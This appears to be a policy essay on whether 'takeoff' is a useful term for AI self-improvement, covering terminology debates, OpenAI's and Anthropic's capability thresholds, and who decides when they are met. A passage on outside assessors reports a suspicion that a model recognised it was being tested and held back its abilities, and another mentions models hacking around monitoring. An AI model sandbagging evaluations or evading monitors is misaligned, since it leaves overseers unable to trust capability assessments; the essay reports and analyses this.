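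People can often deal with this uncertainty by starting early, because beginning treaty negotiations a year too soon usually does much less harm than beginning a year too late. A pause in AI development is a harder case because, if it came too early, it might use up public support before the greatest danger arrived, and an overhang could make progress faster afterwards.

### Which decisions need a date?

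How much evidence people should wait for before acting depends on the cost of the action and the loss it would prevent. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of B in a takeoff, it is worth taking once the probability of a takeoff is above C/B. An emergency plan that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worthwhile above 1%, while a long pause that costs 40 and would prevent the same loss is worthwhile only above 40%. The evidence might justify the emergency plan several years before it justified the pause, so delaying both until an official start date would be a mistake.

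Some decisions require an exact threshold, but it doesn't have to mark the start of a takeoff. For example, GovAI's summary of the paper suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Regulators would need to agree on a measure and a maximum, but they could enforce the limit without deciding whether a takeoff had started.

| Decision | What people need to know | Does it need an exact start? |
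|---|---|---|
| Whether to do safety work now or later | How the value of a month changes as AI improves | No |
| When to begin work on laws and emergency plans | How long they take, and how soon people might need them | No |
| Whether AI is improving too fast | The rate of improvement and the permitted maximum | No |
| When an agreed pause takes effect | Whether the agreed condition has been met | Only if the condition is the start of a takeoff |
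| Whose forecast of a takeoff's length was best | When it started and ended | Yes |

An agreement to pause "when takeoff begins" would be a bad idea, because companies could argue about whether it had begun while their models kept improving. They could instead agree to pause when AI doubled the pace of research, but they could still disagree when the speedup was close to that threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that AI had slightly less than doubled the pace, so whether a pause took effect would have depended on a difference too small to measure.

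## Should the word be dropped, and what would replace it?

In his reply to Garfinkel, Martin considered dropping the word "takeoff". He had in mind another disputed term, "utility function", a rule that gives every possible outcome a number according to how much an agent prefers it. It is hard to say which AI systems have one. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had proposed dropping that term and asking the simpler questions of which agents it is reasonable to describe as having goals and which of those goals are dangerous.

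Ngo was talking about utility functions, and Martin drew the parallel to takeoff. He wrote that "takeoff" might be another term to retire as meaningless, but thought people could keep it because a takeoff isn't always a strictly defined interval.

Martin also compared the problem with utility functions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Dennett held that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do. Dennett's examples ranged from thermostats to people, and Martin's ranged from programs that search for the best move in a game to agents that act at random. Martin thought the intentional stance was either a good analogy for the problem or the same problem in other words. Either way, he said, people who accept Dennett's idea should also accept that an AI's utility function need not be well defined.

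Martin didn't apply the comparison to takeoff, but it extends easily. We could call a stretch of AI progress a takeoff whenever that helps us predict or prepare for it, even if there is no fact about when it started. But Ngo could drop "utility function" because he had simpler questions to put in its place. Whether we can drop "takeoff" too depends on what people would say instead.

### "Slow" takeoffs that finish first

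Some of the confusion comes from the adjectives. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the use of "slow" for progress that is merely smooth. A smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI that helps a little with research makes better AI arrive sooner, as in Martin's model. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. The post's writer had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, and worried that officials new to the subject would hear "slow" and think they had plenty of time.

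One reader remembered people dismissing Yudkowsky's "foom" as science fiction and recommending Christiano's slow takeoff as the sensible alternative. This reader recalled Christiano describing something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take a year and a half if the original took 150 years. Another reader thought Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years, but even this is faster than most people would guess from the word "slow".

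The writer suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The writer thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" would also work, but doubted that people would accept so many syllables. A poll under the post offered about a dozen options, including "hare" and "tortoise". One reader proposed "exponential" and "explosive" because "smooth" might sound too pleasant. Another similarly objected that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all suggest that ordinary people would have time to understand events and keep control of them, when the same events might look very abrupt to anyone outside the field.

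Another objection was that smoothness is the wrong thing to name. One reader cared most about how long it takes to get from the first AI that could transform the world to AI far beyond human ability. If the first required 3 × 10^33 operations and the second 10^34, developers would need only about 3.3 times as much computing for the second, and might get there a year later by smoothly scaling up the same methods. That takeoff would be both smooth and short, and it could still be far in the future.

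One pair of adjectives can't cover everything people want to know about a takeoff. The same reader listed several other questions: whether AI speeds up only software or chip production too, whether progress comes in many small steps, whether anyone can predict it, and whether developers can train a model at any level of ability they choose or have to skip some levels.

Another reader objected to every pair on the list. "Slow" can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Some people might count from when AI doubles the speed of AI research, and others from when AI makes it ten times faster. This reader preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them. The start would be when AI becomes capable enough for senior officials to take AGI seriously. The end would be when some group of AIs, working together, could take over the world if they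 wanted to. Governments could take unprecedented action during that period, so its length matters to anyone planning such action.

However, as the reader conceded, both ends of that gap are vague and depend on more than AI. If an election brought in officials who paid less attention, the takeoff would start later and be shorter, even though AI had progressed at the same pace. The gap is a reasonable measure of the time a government has left, but a poor way to compare how fast two AI technologies improve.

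Another suggestion is to add a unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "decades-long takeoff". This is probably the easiest improvement, because it requires no new vocabulary and is hard to mistake for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It still leaves the starting point undefined.

Almost everyone in this discussion wanted to keep the word "takeoff". The exception was a reader who said that people who talk about slow and fast takeoff probably aren't thinking clearly, and should avoid the phrases and ask why they wanted to discuss the subject. That is much closer to Ngo's proposal for "utility function".

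### Other names for the same process

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is the most obvious replacement for "takeoff", and AI companies now use it freely. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected RSI to bring more acceleration within a year. The Random Archivist's *2027* collects both remarks.

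OpenAI and Google may not disagree here, since OpenAI ruled out full autonomy and Brin described researchers and models working together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also uses the term "RSI" more loosely. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki expects the current pace of progress to lead to RSI, in which AI systems increasingly help to improve later ones. The word "increasingly" doesn't give RSI a clear starting point either.

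The name also covers some modest activities. In October 2026, researchers published RSI Arena, a test in which ten AI agents each received a base language model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a professionally trained version, according to The Random Archivist. This is evidence that AI can do part of the work of building AI, but people chose the starting model, the goal and the budget. Most people who worry about RSI have more than this in mind. The terminology was still unsettled in November 2026, when the policy writer Dean Ball published a post, discussed by Zvi, on what to call RSI and how to approach it.

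"Intelligence explosion" has one clear advantage over "RSI" because it can name the acceleration of AI research separately from its automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a GovAI paper by Alan Chan and his co-authors, treats them as separate events in its title. Someone who used "RSI" for both could easily miss that either can happen without the other. If chips were scarce enough, a company might hand all of its research to AI and progress hardly any faster. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace while people still direct the research.

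But "intelligence explosion" has no clear starting point either, because Chan and colleagues left a precise definition for later. It also suggests something sudden and violent, which makes it an awkward name for a process that might take several years.

### Thresholds in place of a period

A more thorough replacement would stop naming the period and ask whether AI has reached particular capabilities. AI companies already work this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds for self-improvement are as follows:

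| Threshold | What the model has to do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply strong security controls |
| Critical, early sign | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards and security |
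| Critical, late sign | Bring about a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months | The same |

Either sign is enough to reach Critical. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the shorter time is four weeks.

The response to High self-improvement is fairly light. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it triggers only security controls, while High cyber capabilities also trigger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI treats High as a milestone by which it should have made good progress on the much larger safety and security investments that Critical would require.

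Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a test of whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed at that level. According to The Random Archivist, the company's safety planning also called it plausible that AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

The two companies have therefore set different thresholds for acceleration. A laboratory that tripled its pace for a year would be well past Anthropic's doubling but well short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup. That would be a serious problem if a law referred to "the" threshold for self-improvement, but at least anyone can see the difference. If two companies had promised to be careful "once takeoff begins", the same disagreement could have gone unnoticed for years.

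OpenAI's two signs of Critical could also be far apart. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches five times its present pace about fifteen months after AI fully automates AI research. The early sign, a superhuman research scientist, would appear near the start of that period. The late sign would take the full fifteen months, plus several more to show that the pace had lasted. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate while waiting for confirmation.

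### What OpenAI and Anthropic have found

In 2025, in the first launch under this version of the framework, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini didn't reach High in any of the three areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports a result much closer to the High threshold. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which OpenAI said was still below the score it takes as an indication of High.

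In November, GPT-6.2 Astra met what OpenAI calls the "High threshold for AI Self-Improvement capabilities." Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's determination, which also says that Sol, released at the same time, does not meet it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first public model at this level. OpenAI's claim covers only released models, so an internal model could have reached the threshold earlier.

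OpenAI used five tests for the decision. The model had to find the causes of failed experiments, speed up calculations on OpenAI's chips, train a small language model more quickly, improve an already trained model, and enter machine-learning competitions.

The Random Archivist reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cut the small language model's training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol cut it by 14.59%. That makes Astra's training runs about 1.75 times as fast as the starting version and Sol's about 1.17 times as fast. In September, OpenAI gave the best human result on this test as a cut of 72.38%, which is about 3.6 times as fast. So a model can reach High while the best human solution is still about twice as fast. OpenAI also warned that the test uses a tiny training setup and doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the largest scale.

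OpenAI defines High by how much more its researchers get done with the model, but none of the five tests measures that. Somebody has to decide what combination of scores amounts to giving each of them a mid-career research engineer. Zvi thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own, but are good enough when combined with the experience of people who use the model at OpenAI. That seems fair, though outsiders don't have that experience and can't check it.

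The result does favour thresholds over a general index in one respect. Zvi notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so anyone who watched only that index would have missed a large difference between them in a kind of work that matters for self-improvement.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its private estimate in August and METR's in November were both just under a doubling, but METR's covers the whole speedup, including the part that didn't come from AI. Anthropic could therefore be very close to meeting a test based on the total pace and noticeably further from meeting one based on AI's contribution.

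### Do thresholds have clear edges?

"Very capable", "mid-career", "superhuman" and "several months" are all vague, so OpenAI's thresholds have borderline cases just as takeoff does. The comparison with 2024 will also become harder, because researchers who joined later have no 2024 record to compare with, and those who were there will gradually forget how long their work took.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it paused some of its work on the model. It then ran more tests, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI didn't know during August whether the model had met it, but still had a reason to act.

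This is a sensible way to use a vague threshold. If people can act sensibly on a capability threshold while they are unsure whether AI has crossed it, the lack of an exact start isn't enough reason to drop "takeoff". Capability thresholds are better mainly because people know what evidence to look for, whereas they could not have run a few more tests to check whether takeoff had begun.

### Who decides?

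OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for or govern a company that would lose time and money if it had to halt development. Zvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High, but the company could have drawn a different conclusion from the same five scores, and few outsiders could have objected.

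OpenAI can also change the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that its models are approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in a document that largely dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). There are good reasons to revise three-year-old rules, but when a company changes its thresholds just as its models reach them, it is hard to tell from outside whether it is learning from experience or making the rules easier to meet. OpenAI was at least adding safeguards at the time, including new monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin.

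Outside assessors could help. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, the company is starting to work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This is valuable, but judging whether safeguards work is different from deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical capability.

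Different assessors can also get different answers. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to do little better than GPT-6 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. OpenAI did find more signs that this model could recognise a test than it had found with its predecessor. If models hide what they can do, a company may not find out until long afterwards that it has crossed a threshold, including one for research ability.

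### Can a list of capabilities miss the takeoff?

A list of thresholds treats each capability separately, but capabilities can strengthen one another. An AI that makes calculations run faster on the same chips lets researchers run more experiments. If it also finds bugs quickly, fewer of those experiments fail. The next model the researchers train may then be better at both jobs.

Small gains can add up in a way that no single test would show. In the earlier calculation of whether AI research sustains its own acceleration, the strength of the feedback was the product of three factors. If that product is 0.6 and each factor rises by 20%, the product becomes 1.04, and the loop goes from fading out to sustaining itself. If a company had a separate alarm for each factor, set to go off at a rise of 25%, none of them would go off.

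OpenAI was aware of this problem. It made self-improvement a separate category in 2025 because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could have harmful effects that are hard to predict. OpenAI also warns in the framework that a model capable of hacking around its monitoring could make every other risk harder to track. The late sign for Critical measures the overall pace of progress, so it would pick up the combined effect of many small gains.

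But OpenAI's framework has nothing between High and that fivefold speedup except the early sign. If the company's research became three times as fast while people still supplied the best ideas, the framework would require the same security controls as it did when the model reached High. METR made a similar complaint about one of Anthropic's risk reports. Companies could fix this by adding thresholds at two and three times the old pace. A list can therefore account for feedback if it includes the overall pace of progress.

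### Drop it, define it, or use it for a shape?

Dropping "takeoff" from laws, safety frameworks and agreements between companies would do no harm, because these need a condition that somebody can check. The word is also unnecessary for reporting measurements, since a statement like "Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before" is clearer without it.

It would be harder to do without the word when discussing what happens between thresholds. People who know that a model has reached High will want to know how long it will be until one reaches Critical, and whether the pace will keep rising on the way. Those are questions about a takeoff, so people who stopped using the word would soon need another, and the history of "RSI" suggests that the new word would also pick up several meanings. Ngo's case differs mainly in that his simpler questions could replace "utility function",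 whereas a list of thresholds leaves out how quickly one follows another.

Keeping the word but stating a definition avoids most of the confusion, and careful forecasters already do this. But a forecaster may define takeoff as the period from the automation of coding to superintelligence, and a newspaper will probably leave out the definition and report only that takeoff will last a year. One option in the LessWrong poll would make this less likely by having forecasters estimate the time until AI transforms the world, until it fully matches people, and until it is far beyond them. Someone who answered "two, four and five years" would be predicting a three-year takeoff if it starts when AI transforms the world, or a one-year takeoff if it starts when AI fully matches people, and readers could use the figure they needed.

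Martin himself used the word more loosely, to describe a shape of growth. This use can't mislead anyone about a starting date because it doesn't imply one, and it works well in a general discussion of what the future might look like. But the shape depends on the choice of scale, so saying only that AI progress "looks like a takeoff" conveys little.

The best compromise is probably to keep "takeoff" as a loose name for the whole transition, and to give a start and an end whenever somebody attaches a date or a length to it. When a decision depends on that date or length, people should name the threshold they are using. "Slow takeoff" is harder to defend because it might mean "gradual" or "years-long", and either of those words would be more precise.
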